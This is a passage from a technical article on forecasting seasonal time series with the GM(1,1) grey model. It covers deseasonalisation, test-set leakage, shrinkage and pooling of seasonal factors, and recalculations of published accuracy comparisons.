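| 2, Q1 | 112.55 | 112.96 | 530.75 | 474.27 |
| 2, Q2 | 115.93 | 116.41 | 647.15 | 588.95 |
| 2, Q3 | 119.41 | 118.89 | 766.04 | 706.60 |
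| 2, Q4 | 122.99 | 122.51 | 888.55 | 827.30 |
| 3, Q1 | 126.68 | 126.77 | 1015.32 | 951.94 |
| 3, Q2 | 130.48 | 130.96 | 1146.28 | 1080.80 |
| 3, Q3 | 134.39 | 134.23 | 1280.51 | 1213.39 |
| 3, Q4 | 138.42 | 138.76 | 1419.27 | 1349.89 |

The deseasonalised series stays within 0.5% of the true level. Regressing its last eleven values on the background values gives $a = -0.02991$ and $b = 98.24$, which means growth of 3.04% a quarter. With these numbers the forecasting equation becomes

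$$\hat d(k+1) = 99.74 \times 1.03036^{\,k}$$

where $d$ stands for the deseasonalised series. Setting $k = 12$ gives 142.81 for the first quarter of year 4.

### Step 4: the forecast

Reseasonalising takes one multiplication per quarter. The last two columns of the table show the results of fitting GM(1,1) directly to the twelve observations, without seasonal adjustment.

| Year 4 | Forecast level | Factor | Forecast | Implied value | Error | Forecast from raw data | Error |
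|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | 142.81 | 0.7967 | 113.8 | 114.1 | −0.2% | 139.3 | +22.2% |
| Q2 | 147.15 | 1.0996 | 161.8 | 161.5 | +0.2% | 142.6 | −11.7% |
| Q3 | 151.62 | 1.3037 | 197.7 | 196.6 | +0.5% | 145.9 | −25.8% |
| Q4 | 156.22 | 0.8000 | 125.0 | 124.6 | +0.3% | 149.2 | +19.7% |

The MAPE is 0.3% with seasonal adjustment and 19.9% without it. The model fitted to the raw data has $a = -0.02286$, or growth of 2.3% a quarter, so it underestimates the trend as well as missing the seasonal pattern. Its forecast total for the year is 3.3% too low. Repeating last year's four values would have been more accurate, with a MAPE of 11.1%.

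The small remaining errors are the sum of two percentage errors, one in the forecast level and one in the seasonal factor. The level is 0.2 to 0.3% too high throughout. The factor is 0.4% too low in the first quarter, which makes the first forecast low, and 0.3% too high in the third, which gives the third forecast the largest error.

An error of 0.3% doesn't show that the method works on real data, because this series has steady exponential growth, fixed seasonal factors and almost no noise, as the method assumes. A much cruder method also does well here. Raising each of last year's quarters by 12.7%, the growth in the annual total from year 2 to year 3, gives a MAPE of about 0.35%.

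When the seasonal swings do not grow with the level, the same steps work with subtraction and addition. Hikmah and Kartikasari did this for Indonesian palm oil production by subtracting seasonal amounts that sum to zero over the year, fitting GM(1,1) to the remainder and adding the amounts back.

### Dividing inside the running total

SGM(1,1), the model of Wang and colleagues, divides each observation by its factor inside the running total, so its running total $x_s^{(1)}$ is that of the deseasonalised series $d$. The remaining steps also match the procedure above. The regression equation, as Sui and Qian give it, is

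$$\frac{x^{(0)}(k)}{f_s(k)} + a_s z_s^{(1)}(k) = b_s$$

where $z_s^{(1)}$ is the background value of the new running total. The first term is $d(k)$, so this is the GM(1,1) equation for the deseasonalised series. It has the same left-hand side, the same regressors and therefore the same $a$ and $b$. The last step of SGM(1,1) takes the difference of two fitted running totals and multiplies it by the factor:

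$$\hat x^{(0)}(k+1) = f_s(k+1)\left[\hat x_s^{(1)}(k+1) - \hat x_s^{(1)}(k)\right]$$

The bracketed term is the GM(1,1) forecast of $d(k+1)$, and multiplying it by the seasonal factor reseasonalises it. With the same factors, SGM(1,1) and the four-step procedure give identical forecasts.

Sui and Qian's wind-power figures confirm that SGM(1,1) starts from the deseasonalised observation. The first observation is 204.0 and its seasonal factor, before rounding, is 0.924. Dividing the first by the second gives 220.8, which is close to the 220.74 at which the model's fitted running total starts.

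Each seasonal factor describes a single quarter, so dividing by the factors has to come before summing the data. For the first year of the example, summing the raw data first and then dividing the totals would give 100.4, 175.5, 253.9 and 522.5, which do not form a smooth curve.

If SGM(1,1) beats "GM(1,1) with seasonal adjustment", the difference must therefore come from how the two sets of factors were estimated, or from a later modification. Cheng and Liu (2023), for example, modify the idea in *A New Method for Quarterly-Data Predictions Based on the Extended Grey Model*. They multiply each observation by a number $D$ inside the running total and divide the forecast by $D$ at the end. Since $D$ is the reciprocal of a seasonal factor, this step still deseasonalises the data. But they also add sine and cosine terms to the grey equation, which can capture part of the seasonal pattern, and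 they find $D$ by a numerical search instead of averaging ratios.

### How many years to use

Old data help to average out noise, but they can also reflect a trend that has ended. The next table shows both effects for the trend alone, using the true level from the example and assuming that the forecaster knows the seasonal factors exactly. In the first row, growth slows from 3% to 1% a quarter in year 3 and stays there. In the second, growth remains 3%, but noise makes the last observation 3% too high. The entries are the forecast errors for the first and fourth quarters of year 4.

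| Change to the series | GM(1,1) on all 12 quarters | GM(1,1) on the last 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth slows to 1% in year 3 | +3.5%, +7.3% | 0.0%, 0.0% |
| Last observation 3% too high | +1.2%, +1.7% | +4.1%, +9.0% |

A short window is perfect in the first case and bad in the second. A forecaster often cannot tell from twelve quarters of data which case applies. A 3% error in one quarter is not unusual, so I would be wary of fitting the trend to a single year.

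The seasonal factors and the trend can be estimated from different years. Averaging over more years makes the factors less noisy as long as the seasonal pattern is stable, but the trend may need to be fitted to recent data only. For example, a forecaster can estimate the factors from five years of data, deseasonalise all five years, and fit GM(1,1) to the last two.

The choice of years can noticeably change the seasonal factors. Sui and Qian estimated their wind-power factors first from 20 quarters and later from 37, and the first-quarter factor rose from 0.99 to 1.03. For a given trend, that raises every first-quarter forecast by 4%.

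### The deseasonalised series or a smoothed trend

Some forecasters fit the grey model to a smoothed trend instead of the deseasonalised series. Sui and Qian use centred averages, and Wang and Sun use the X-12 trend. Cheng and Liu describe a version that uses the Hodrick–Prescott filter, a standard smoother in economics. In every case, the last step is still to multiply the forecast by seasonal factors.

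The example has eight centred averages, from 105.75 to 131.13. Fitting GM(1,1) to them gives an estimated growth rate of 3.07% a quarter, and reseasonalising gives forecasts of 114.1, 162.3, 198.3 and 125.4. The MAPE is 0.5%, slightly worse than the 0.3% from the deseasonalised series.

The averages end two quarters before the data. A forecast for the fourth quarter of year 4 is six steps beyond the last average but only four beyond the last deseasonalised value, so any error in the growth rate compounds over two more quarters. A slowdown in the last two quarters of data would also barely show, because those quarters get little weight in the final averages. The X-12 trend runs to the end of the data, but its most recent values are computed from one-sided averages and will change when more data arrive.

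Smoothing might help with a noisy series, because it spreads one odd quarter over several averages. The gain is probably small, since least squares already averages over all the points. Smoothing certainly makes the fit look better. Neighbouring averages share most of their observations, so a smooth curve passes close to them almost whatever the data are like. A low in-sample error on a smoothed trend is therefore weak evidence that the forecasts will be accurate.

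### Whether to re-estimate after each observation

Suppose the first quarter of year 4 is 130, rather than the 114 that the construction implies. If the forecaster keeps the old factors and refits GM(1,1) with the new value, estimated growth rises from 3.0% to 3.7% a quarter, and the forecast for the second quarter rises from 162 to 171.

Re-estimating the factors as well only changes the first-quarter factor from 0.797 to 0.798. The new observation has no ratio of its own until the next two quarters are known, but it does enter the centred average for the third quarter of year 3, which lowers the third-quarter factor from 1.304 to 1.299. A surprise in one season therefore affects the trend almost entirely at first, and enters the estimate of its own season's factor half a year later.

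That is the right response if the whole level has jumped, although 171 would then still be too low. If the first quarter was a one-off, or if first quarters are becoming stronger, 162 was the better forecast. A reasonable compromise is to refit the grey model every quarter but re-estimate the seasonal factors once a year, when every season has gained one new ratio.

Re-estimating the seasonal factors also changes every past value of the deseasonalised series. More elaborate decompositions have the same problem. *A Novel Method Combines Moving Fronts, Data Decomposition and Deep Learning* (2023) split a yearly series beginning in 1871 into components and found that adding one more year, 2001, changed the components for all earlier years.

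### Why the test years must stay out of the factors

Later observations alter earlier results, so a test of the method can easily become invalid. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) defines data leakage as accidentally building a model with data from the test set or any other data that would not be available when forecasting. Its examples include smoothing or decomposing a whole series before splitting it into training and test data. Estimating seasonal factors from all the years and then "forecasting" the last one leaks data in the same way.

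In the example, suppose the actual values for year 4 are 130, 162, 197 and 125, so that only the first quarter is unusual. Forecasts made from the first three years are 12.5% too low in that quarter and almost exact in the other three, giving a MAPE of 3.2%. Estimating the factors from all four years, while still fitting GM(1,1) to the first three, raises the first-quarter factor from 0.797 to 0.824, because the estimate now includes the value of 130. The first-quarter error falls to 9.2% and the MAPE to 2.7%. These lower errors don't show that the method has improved, because the forecasts use year 4 data and could not have been made at the end of year 3.

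A simple calculation gives the usual size of the bias. Suppose the level is known, and each year supplies one ratio per season, equal to the true factor plus an independent error with variance $\sigma^2$. With $J$ training years, an honest forecast error combines the test year's own error with the error in the average of $J$ ratios. If the test year is included in the average, part of its error cancels:

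$$\text{honest: } \sigma^2\left(1 + \frac{1}{J}\right) \qquad\qquad \text{leaked: } \sigma^2\left(1 - \frac{1}{J+1}\right)$$

Dividing the second by the first and taking the square root gives $J/(J+1)$. With two ratios per season, the leaked RMSE is on average a third too small. With three it is a quarter too small, and with nine only a tenth. The bias is worst for short series. (In the example the first-quarter error fell by about a quarter, not a third, because the value of 130 also raised the moving average that it was divided by.)

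The forecaster has to remove the test year from the series before computing the centred averages. Discarding only the ratios dated in the test year is not enough, because the averages for the last two training quarters also contain test data. *Tourist arrival forecasting with game-theoretic social influence weighting and deep learning* (2025) proves the same point for a wavelet decomposition, whose components at any date give later values the same weights as earlier ones. The paper's test therefore repeats the decomposition for each forecast, using only the data up to that month.

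Grey forecasting studies vary in which data they use for seasonal adjustment. Hikmah and Kartikasari decomposed only the 47 months before their test month, and Sui and Qian state that their first set of seasonal factors comes from the training data. Tseng and colleagues write only that they deseasonalised "the original time series", so it is unclear whether they included the test year.

Cheng and Liu modelled China's quarterly GDP from 2017 to 2021 and called the last three quarters predictions, but they also used those quarters to fit the model, so their test does not measure forecasting accuracy. Their search chooses the seasonal factors and several other parameters to minimise the larger of two errors, the MAPE on the first part of the data and the MAPE on the last three quarters. The reported errors are 1.49% and 1.48%, nearly equal, as one would expect from a search that always works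 on the larger one. A second version, in which the factors change linearly over time, has 19 adjustable numbers and is scored on 19 quarters. Its reported prediction error is 1.24%, against 4.8 to 7.5% for four other models.

(The printed errors do not match the printed forecasts either. Recalculating from the forecasts gives 3.6% and 1.7% for the first version, and 3.8% and 1.5% for the second.)

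The same problem arises, less visibly, when a forecaster tries several windows or smoothing methods and reports whichever did best on the test year. The forecaster should make those choices using only the training data too, for instance by comparing the options on the last training year. After the test, the forecaster should re-estimate everything from the full series, including the test year, before making real forecasts, as Sui and Qian did for 2021 to 2024.

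## How far can factors from a few years of data be trusted?

GM(1,1) is used mainly because it needs only four observations. Monthly seasonal factors need far more data, and even three years of monthly figures leave just two ratios for each month from which to estimate its factor. The grey model has two parameters to estimate, while the seasonal pattern has eleven, because the twelve factors must average 1.

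### The standard error of a factor

Write $\sigma$ for the typical size of the noise in one ratio, as a fraction of the level, and $J$ for the number of ratios per season. If the noise in different years is independent, the standard error of a factor (the typical gap between the estimate and the true value) is about

$$\text{SE}(f_s) \approx \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{J}}$$

| Years of data | Ratios per season | SE with 3% noise | SE with 6% noise | SE with 10% noise |
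|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 3.0% | 6.0% | 10.0% |
| 3 | 2 | 2.1% | 4.2% | 7.1% |
| 4 | 3 | 1.7% | 3.5% | 5.8% |
| 5 | 4 | 1.5% | 3.0% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 9 | 1.0% | 2.0% | 3.3% |

The usual 95% range extends two standard errors either side of the estimate. With 6% noise and three years of data, an estimated December factor of 1.08 is consistent with a true factor between about 1.00 and 1.16, so the forecaster cannot conclude from these data that December is a strong month. Halving the standard error requires four times as many ratios, and the seasonal pattern may change before the forecaster has collected them.

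The forecaster also has to estimate $\sigma$ from how far each season's ratios scatter around their own mean. Two ratios for one month give a very poor estimate of the noise, so it is better to average the variance over all the seasons. Even then, the estimated variance is typically wrong by about 40% with twelve pairs of ratios, from monthly data, and by about 70% with four pairs, from quarterly data.

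Better factors can noticeably improve a forecast from three years of data, but the possible gain is limited. With a known level, the forecast error has variance $\sigma^2(1 + 1/J)$, where $J$ is the number of ratios per season, as in the earlier calculation of leakage bias. Perfect factors would remove only the $1/J$ term, which would cut the RMSE by 18% with two ratios per season, 11% with four and 5% with nine. Errors in the trend reduce the possible gain further.

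### Why noise exaggerates the season

Noise raises a factor as often as it lowers it, so the estimate for any given month is about right on average. The estimated factors as a group are nevertheless too far apart. If $\hat f_s$ is the estimate and $f_s$ the true factor, the average squared distance from 1 is

$$E\left[(\hat f_s - 1)^2\right] = (f_s - 1)^2 + \text{SE}^2$$

The second term is always positive. With 6% noise and two ratios per month, the estimated factors for a monthly series with no seasonality would on average differ by about 14 percentage points between the strongest and weakest months. Reseasonalising with these factors would add a pattern that does not exist.

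Miller and Williams (2004), in *Damping seasonal factors*, tested X-12-ARIMA on simulated series under 90 sets of conditions. They chose the conditions to resemble the monthly data in the M3 competition, a public contest between forecasting methods. The X-12-ARIMA factors consistently overstated the true seasonal variation, by about as much as statistical theory predicts, so more elaborate software does not avoid the problem. Williams (2007), in *Seasonality Shrinkage Procedures for Small Samples*, adds that factors from short series are also very sensitive to outliers, and recommends shrinkage as the safe choice.

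### The James–Stein formula

Shrinkage pulls each estimated factor part of the way back towards 1. The best-known rule comes from the statisticians James and Stein, who showed in 1961 that pulling several noisy estimates towards a common point lowers their total squared error on average. Miller and Williams applied it to seasonal factors in 2003. Mao and Zhang (2014), in *Theory and Application of James-Stein Seasonal Forecasting Model for Short Time Series*, give a version for additive seasonal amounts, which shrink towards zero. For factors that shrink towards 1, it becomes

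$$f_s^{*} = 1 + (1 - W)(f_s - 1), \qquad W = \frac{(m-2)\,D}{\sum_{s}(f_s - 1)^2}, \qquad D = \frac{m-1}{m}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{J}$$

Here $f_s$ is the estimated factor, $m$ is the seasonal period and $D$ is the variance of one estimated factor, which is slightly below $\sigma^2/J$ because the factors have to average 1. In this formula $\sigma$ is the noise in a single observation, which for monthly data is almost the same as the noise in a ratio. $W$ is the fraction of each factor's distance from 1 that the forecaster removes. It is large when the noise could account for most of the spread between the factors. If $W$ comes out above 1, it is sensible to set it to 1, which makes every factor 1 and leaves the data without seasonal adjustment.

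(A stricter version allows for only $m-1$ of the factors being free. It changes $W$ by about 2% for monthly data but lowers it by a third for quarterly data.)

The next table shows the formula applied to an invented monthly series with 6% noise and two ratios per month. The estimated factors are the true factors plus errors about as large as the standard error implies.

| Month | True factor | Estimated | Shrunk |
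|---|---|---|---|
| January | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| February | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| March | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| April | 1.00 | 1.06 | 1.04 |
| May | 1.03 | 1.04 | 1.03 |
| June | 1.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| July | 1.04 | 1.09 | 1.06 |
| August | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| September | 1.01 | 1.04 | 1.03 |
| October | 1.02 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| November | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| December | 1.08 | 1.07 | 1.04 |

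The variance $D$ is (11/12) × 0.06²/2 = 0.00165, and the squared distances of the estimated factors from 1 add up to 0.0452. This gives $W$ = 10 × 0.00165/0.0452 = 0.365, so each factor moves a little over a third of the way to 1. The root mean squared error of the twelve factors falls from 4.0 to 3.0 percentage points.

Shrinking improves the factors for seven months, leaves two the same and makes three worse, including February and December, which have the largest true effects. The formula moves every factor toward 1 by the same proportion, whether its distance from 1 is noise or a real peak. If December's true factor were 1.20, as it might be for a shop, the factors would be further apart and $W$ would fall to about 0.20, but shrinking would still take about 4 points off a real peak. It would raise December's typical error from 4.1 to 5.2 points, although it would still reduce the total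 error over the year.

When the seasonal pattern is strong compared with the noise, shrinkage makes almost no difference. Sui and Qian's wind-power factors of 0.99, 1.12, 0.82 and 1.07 each come from four ratios. If the noise were 6%, the formula would move them less than 3% of the way towards 1, taking the lowest from 0.82 to 0.825.

### Does shrinkage improve the forecasts?

Miller and Williams (2003), in *Shrinkage estimators of time series seasonal factors*, tested two ways of shrinking factors from the ratio-to-moving-average method, the James–Stein and Lemon–Krutchkoff estimators. Lemon–Krutchkoff replaces each factor with a weighted average of all the factors, giving most weight to those of similar size, so it reduces an isolated peak less than James–Stein does. Both estimators gave more accurate forecasts than unshrunk factors on monthly series from the first M-competition, a forecasting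 contest.

Only part of this result has been reproduced. In *Reproducibility in Forecasting Research* (Boylan, Goodwin and colleagues, 2015), two teams independently repeated the test on the same 55 series. Their final results nearly matched each other but not the original results. The table shows one team's average MAPE.

| Months ahead | Unshrunk factors | James–Stein | Lemon–Krutchkoff |
|---|---|---|---|
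| 1 | 7.01% | 7.45% | 6.92% |
| 3 | 8.28% | 8.16% | 7.85% |
| 6 | 9.21% | 9.21% | 8.96% |
| 12 | 11.43% | 11.53% | 11.38% |
| 18 | 12.98% | 13.07% | 12.92% |

Lemon–Krutchkoff lowered the error at every horizon, by a relative 0.4% to 5.2%. James–Stein clearly lowered it only at three months and raised it at one month. The results also did not support the 2003 paper's guidelines, which base the choice of method partly on how skewed the set of factors is.

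Whether James–Stein factors beat unshrunk ones depends on the details of the test. They did so at all five horizons in an earlier run, in which one team updated its forecasts during the test period and used the test errors to choose a smoothing method for the deseasonalised data. An advantage that depends on such choices is probably small.

Miller and Williams's much larger 2004 study used the 1,428 monthly series of the M3 competition. Shrinking the X-12 factors before forecasting lowered the average MAPE by 1.4% to 4.9%, depending on the horizon, and improved the forecasts for 59% to 65% of the series. In the simulations, where the true factors are known, shrinkage cut the error in the seasonal estimates by up to 79% and never raised it by more than a trivial amount.

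The 79% figure is the best case for the error in the seasonal estimates alone, while the 4.9% figure refers to the whole forecast, which also contains trend errors and new noise. The M3 series also have at least four years of monthly data for fitting, so their factors are better than those from a typical grey forecasting sample. Shrinkage helped most in the simulations when noise was large compared with the season. That suggests larger gains for short, noisy series, though the forecaster then has less data to estimate the noise and choose $W$ from.

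Armstrong's *Damped Seasonality Factors*, which introduces the journal debate on the 2004 paper, puts the gain from shrinking seasonal factors at about 4%. He compares this with an older result for 68 monthly series, where seasonal adjustment reduced the MAPE from 23.0% to 17.7%. Adjusting at all therefore matters several times as much as shrinking the factors. He also reports that a simpler rule, which sets the amount of shrinkage only by the number of years of data, brought no improvement and probably shrank the factors too much. Forecasters therefore have to consider the noise in a series as well as its length.

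### The reply from seasonal-adjustment specialists

Findley, Wills and Monsell (2004), in *Seasonal adjustment perspectives on "Damping seasonal factors"*, judged the same methods by the quality of the deseasonalised series, which is what a statistical office publishes. They studied only the roughly 500 M3 series with multiplicative seasonality. Global shrinkage, which pulls in all the factors by the same proportion, did not help and gave demonstrably incorrect results for a few series. Local shrinkage, which adjusts the factors by different amounts, raised the share of series with an acceptable automatic adjustment from 40% to almost 50%. SEATS, the model-based alternative to X-11, did even better for some series.

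The 900 or so series outside the group of 500 have either no seasonal pattern or an additive one. Where there is no seasonal pattern, the correct factors are all 1, so any shrinkage towards 1 improves the estimates. Some of the average forecasting gain on the full M3 set may therefore come from series that needed no seasonal adjustment.

Shrinking too far leaves part of the season in the deseasonalised series. In the few series that the three specialists examined in detail, local shrinkage also left a seasonal pattern in the adjusted data that did not appear without shrinkage. Statistical offices cannot accept such a pattern, because users would take it for real changes in the economy. Forecasters can tolerate it if the total error falls, but grey forecasters have reason to be careful, because GM(1,1) turns leftover seasonal swings in a short sample into a false trend, as it did with the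 raw quarterly data.

In *Implementation issues on shrinkage estimators for seasonal factors*, Ladiray and Quenneville (2004) discuss how to build shrinkage into X-12-ARIMA as a moving average, the operation the program already relies on.

### Pooling factors across similar series

A company with three years of sales for one product often has three years for many others. If the products share a seasonal pattern, the forecaster can estimate it from all of them together. *Generalised Estimators for Seasonal Forecasting by Combining Grouping with Shrinkage Approaches* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2013) describes two ways to do so. Dalhart's method (1974) estimates seasonal factors for each series and averages them. Withycombe's method (1989) adds up the series and estimates one set of factors from the total, which gives products with larger sales more weight.

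Dalhart simulated 100 series with 24 months of data each and got a lower average error with pooled factors than with individual ones. Withycombe used real data for 29 products in six product lines and found that pooling lowered the total squared error in every line, but helped only 17 of the products. In 1993, Bunn and Vassilopoulos compared the methods on 54 series and found that both ways of pooling did better than individual factors, and that Withycombe's did better than Dalhart's.

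The possible gain is easy to calculate when there is no trend, all the series have the same true factors and their noise is independent. With very many series, the error in the shared factors disappears. The ratio of the mean squared forecast error with pooled factors to that with individual ones approaches

$$\frac{1 + 1/(mJ)}{1 + 1/J}$$

where $J$ is now the number of years, because a series without a trend needs no moving average. For quarterly data this is 0.75 with two years and 0.85 with four. In the simulations of Zhang and colleagues, which averaged over two, three and four years of history, pooling only four series lowered the mean squared error by 15%, and pooling 128 lowered it by 20%. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the first few series. Pooling also beat shrinkage of individual factors, even though the simulation set the amount of shrinkage from the true factors, which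 no real forecaster knows.

Real products do not share exactly the same season. In *Formation of Seasonal Groups and Application of Seasonal Indices*, Boylan, Chen and colleagues (2014) tested Dalhart's method on 218 monthly series from the lighting industry. They estimated the factors from four years of data and tested them on a fifth, dividing each absolute error by the average of the actual and forecast values. Pooling within the company's own product groups lowered this error from 50.4% to 49.3% one month ahead, but raised it from 54.7% to 56.7% nine months ahead. Pooling was better at every horizon on a measure based on squared errors, though its advantage fell from 19% at one month to 4% at nine.

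The choice of groups hardly mattered. A clustering program that put 209 of the 218 products into a single group did about as well as the company's seven product groups. Errors were around 50%, so noise in the data probably hid most differences between the products' seasonal patterns.

Pooling can make a steady series worse by bringing in noise from the others. For additive seasons that are the same across $n$ series, pooled factors are better for series $i$ only if

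$$\sigma_i^2 > \frac{\sigma_A^2}{n^2}$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ is the noise variance of the total. If nine products are equally noisy and a tenth is much steadier, the tenth should keep its own factors only when its noise is below about 30% of the others'. This is a rare case, so differences in the seasonal pattern are usually the more important reason not to pool. Boylan, Chen and colleagues obtained their lowest errors by using pooled factors for some products and individual factors for the rest. But they gave each product whichever factors had forecast it better, apparently over the test year itself, so a forecaster could not have made the same choice in advance.

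The forecaster can also combine shrinkage and pooling by pulling a product's factors towards the group's factors instead of towards 1, so that a real Christmas peak common to the group survives. Bunn and Vassilopoulos (1999), in *Comparison of seasonal estimation methods in multi-item short-term forecasting*, tested several rules of this kind on retail sales, and the results favoured them over the older methods. Chen and Boylan (2008), in *Empirical evidence on individual, group and shrinkage seasonal indices*, also found that group factors outperformed individual ones.

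Tseng and colleagues, Hikmah and Kartikasari, and Sui and Qian all reseasonalise their grey forecasts with factors from a single series, without shrinkage or pooling. Pooling would suit grey models because seasonal factors need more data than the models do, and pooling can draw that data from other series. A forecaster with ten months of sales for a new product cannot estimate monthly factors from them, but could borrow the factors of established products and fit GM(1,1) to the ten deseasonalised values. The forecast would then depend on the new product sharing their seasonal pattern, which ten months of data cannot confirm.

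## How accurate have grey forecasts of deseasonalised data been?

In published tests, GM(1,1) consistently forecasts a seasonal series much better after seasonal adjustment. The evidence that it is then more accurate than other seasonal methods is much weaker, because most tests use one series and one test period and leave out simple competing methods. The data for one of the two series in the earliest test are in print, so we can recalculate the forecasts and add the missing methods.

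### The first test

In 2001, Tseng and colleagues compared five models on two monthly series, Taiwan's machinery output and textbook data on a soft drink's sales. They forecast the last twelve months of each series from a single starting point.

One comparison model was SARIMA, a version of ARIMA that also uses values and errors from one seasonal period back. Another was GM(1,1) fitted to the raw data. The other two, a neural network and the grey model GM(1,3), took two earlier values of the series as inputs. These were the values from 12 and 9 months before for machinery, and from 12 and 11 months before for soft drinks. The table gives each model's MAPE on the fitting data and on the twelve test months.

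| Model | Machinery, fit | Machinery, forecast | Soft drinks, fit | Soft drinks, forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GM(1,1), deseasonalised data | 2.41% | 3.45% | 2.83% | 3.14% |
| SARIMA | 3.91% | 3.26% | 5.43% | 14.33% |
| GM(1,1), raw data | 5.88% | 6.45% | 17.44% | 17.92% |
| GM(1,3) | 5.34% | 6.41% | 10.67% | 15.08% |
| Neural network | 2.91% | 6.86% | 3.07% | 6.98% |

Seasonal adjustment cut the forecast error of GM(1,1) by nearly half for machinery and by more than four fifths for soft drinks. SARIMA did slightly better than the adjusted grey model on machinery and far worse on soft drinks.

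The paper also tests whether the differences in mean absolute error are statistically significant. For soft drinks, the adjusted grey model's lead over every rival is significant. For machinery, SARIMA's small lead is not significant, and neither is the adjusted grey model's much larger lead over the raw one. The test uses only twelve errors, and a large part of the raw model's error probably comes from February, when the plants close and a smooth curve misses by thousands. The algebra is a stronger argument for seasonal adjustment here than this test is.

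### Recalculating the machinery forecasts

*Combining neural network model with seasonal time series ARIMA model* (Tseng, Yu and Tzeng, 2002) gives the machinery data for 1991 to 1996, and *A fuzzy seasonal ARIMA model for forecasting* (Tseng and Tzeng, 2002) gives those for 1997. The 2001 paper does not make clear whether its test excluded the test year when calculating the seasonal factors, but we can determine this from these data.

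The paper seems to have estimated its seasonal factors from 1994 to 1996 alone. Factors from those years give $a = -0.00539$ and $b = 23{,}005$, close to the printed −0.00539 and 23,003.99. With 1997 included, the first deseasonalised value would be about 23,118 instead of the printed 23,572. The recalculated forecasts have a MAPE of 3.6%, close to the published 3.45%.

The same data allow a second test, one year earlier. The 2002 paper by Tseng and colleagues forecasts January to November 1996 with SARIMA, leaving out December because its value was exceptionally high. The next table adds recalculated grey forecasts and three simple methods for comparison, for both years. Every method uses at most the three years before the test year. The SARIMA figures are as published.

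| Method | MAPE, Jan–Nov 1996 | MAPE, 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| GM(1,1), deseasonalised data | 3.3% | 3.6% |
| Straight line, same deseasonalised data | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| Last year's value | 3.9% | 6.3% |
| Last year's value, raised by the previous year's growth | 4.7% | 3.3% |
| SARIMA | 6.9% | 3.3% |

The best method changes from one year to the next. The simple rule of raising last year's values by the latest annual growth beat the grey model in 1997 but lost to it in 1996. SARIMA matched this rule in 1997 but was the least accurate of the five methods in 1996. A paper that tested only one of these years could have favoured either the simple rule or the grey model, depending on the year.

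The deseasonalised grey forecasts were fairly accurate in both years, but a straight line through the same data did about as well. At growth of half a per cent a month, the grey model's exponential curve hardly differs from a straight line over four years, so the accuracy comes from averaging the seasonal ratios and fitting a steady trend. I see no sign in these data that the grey equation adds anything.

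Exponential smoothing, which averages past values with weights that decline with age, is another natural alternative. Without a trend term, it gives a MAPE between 3.6% and 4.9% for 1997 on the same deseasonalised series, with smoothing constants from 0.2 to 0.5. The error varies so much because the last observation, December 1996, was unusually high, and a larger constant gives it more weight.

That December also caused the grey model's largest error. Output in December 1996 was about 20% above its centred average, but calculating this ratio requires data from the first half of 1997, so it came too late to be included in the seasonal factors. The December factor of 1.06 is therefore based only on 1994 and 1995. Output was high again in December 1997, and the grey forecast was 9.9% too low. The forecast made by raising the previous year's value was only 1.5% too low, because it used December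 1996.

### Was the soft-drink SARIMA a fair rival?

The grey model's best result is its soft-drink error of 3.14% against SARIMA's 14.33%. SARIMA's error is surprisingly large for a method designed for seasonal data, and the explanation lies in the particular version chosen. Write $D_t$ for the year-on-year growth of sales in logarithms, $D_t = \log y_t - \log y_{t-12}$. The fitted model is then

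$$D_t - D_{t-1} = -0.73\,(D_{t-1} - D_{t-2}) + e_t$$

where $e_t$ is a random error. For forecasting, we set the future errors to zero and apply the equation repeatedly. Each change in growth is −0.73 times the one before, so the changes die out, and forecast growth settles at

$$0.58\,D_n + 0.42\,D_{n-1}$$

where $n$ is the last month of data. The growth forecast for the whole year therefore depends almost entirely on growth in the last two months, November and December. If those months were unusually strong compared with a year earlier, every forecast is too high.

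SARIMA appears to have had the seasonal pattern roughly right but the level wrong. Tseng and Tzeng print intervals around forecasts from the same SARIMA model, and the midpoints of these intervals on the logarithmic scale reproduce its MAPE of 14.33% exactly. All twelve forecasts are too high, by 8% in February and by 21% in October. Dividing them all by 1.143 would reduce the MAPE to 3.3%, about the same as the grey model's, although this correction uses hindsight.

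The statistical test also overstates the evidence, because it treats the twelve monthly errors as separate observations when they mostly repeat one mistaken estimate of growth. Even a test statistic as large as 7.18 is therefore weak evidence of how the two methods would compare from another starting month.

The soft-drink SARIMA also copies the previous year's seasonal pattern, including its noise, because, unlike the machinery SARIMA, it has no term that averages over earlier years. The software chose the form of both models by a standard statistical criterion, so the soft-drink version was a reasonable choice, but I would not call it a strong rival. The usual alternatives, such as Holt–Winters or a SARIMA with smoothing terms for both growth and season, would have depended less on two months.

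SARIMA also had less data than its inventors recommend, which is at least 50 observations and preferably 100, according to the 2002 paper by Tseng and colleagues. SARIMA's error for 1996 falls from 6.86% with 36 months of machinery data to 2.88% with 60, below the grey model's 3.3% with 36. Even the choice of model is unstable with so few data. The SARIMA model in the 2001 paper differs from the one Tseng and Tzeng chose, although both were based on the same 36 months, 1994 to 1996.

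Such data limits are a legitimate part of the case for grey models, because some forecasters have only three years of data rather than five. The comparison supports only the claim that a deseasonalised grey model can beat an automatically chosen SARIMA when the series is short.

### Later tests

The later tests add more series but include few strong competing models. Wang and colleagues tested SGM(1,1), which amounts to deseasonalising and then fitting GM(1,1), on the electricity use of China's primary industries from 2010 to 2016. It was clearly more accurate than three other grey models. Two of these, GM(1,1) and a version of it with parameters found by numerical search, cannot follow a seasonal pattern, so only the third, which allows for seasonal fluctuations, provided a serious comparison.

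A comparison using Turkey's monthly electricity demand has a similar weakness. With data from 1987 to 2013, the SGM(1,1) that fits a separate GM(1,1) to each calendar month forecast 2014 with a MAPE of 5.18%, against 8.39% for a single GM(1,1). The comparison omitted SARIMA and Holt–Winters, although 27 years of data would have been ample for both.

Hikmah and Kartikasari compared GM(1,1) after additive seasonal adjustment with the SGM(1,1) that uses rolling one-year totals. The mean errors for Indonesian palm oil production were 0.96% and 3.69% respectively, but each is the error of a single forecast because the test period was one month, December 2017.

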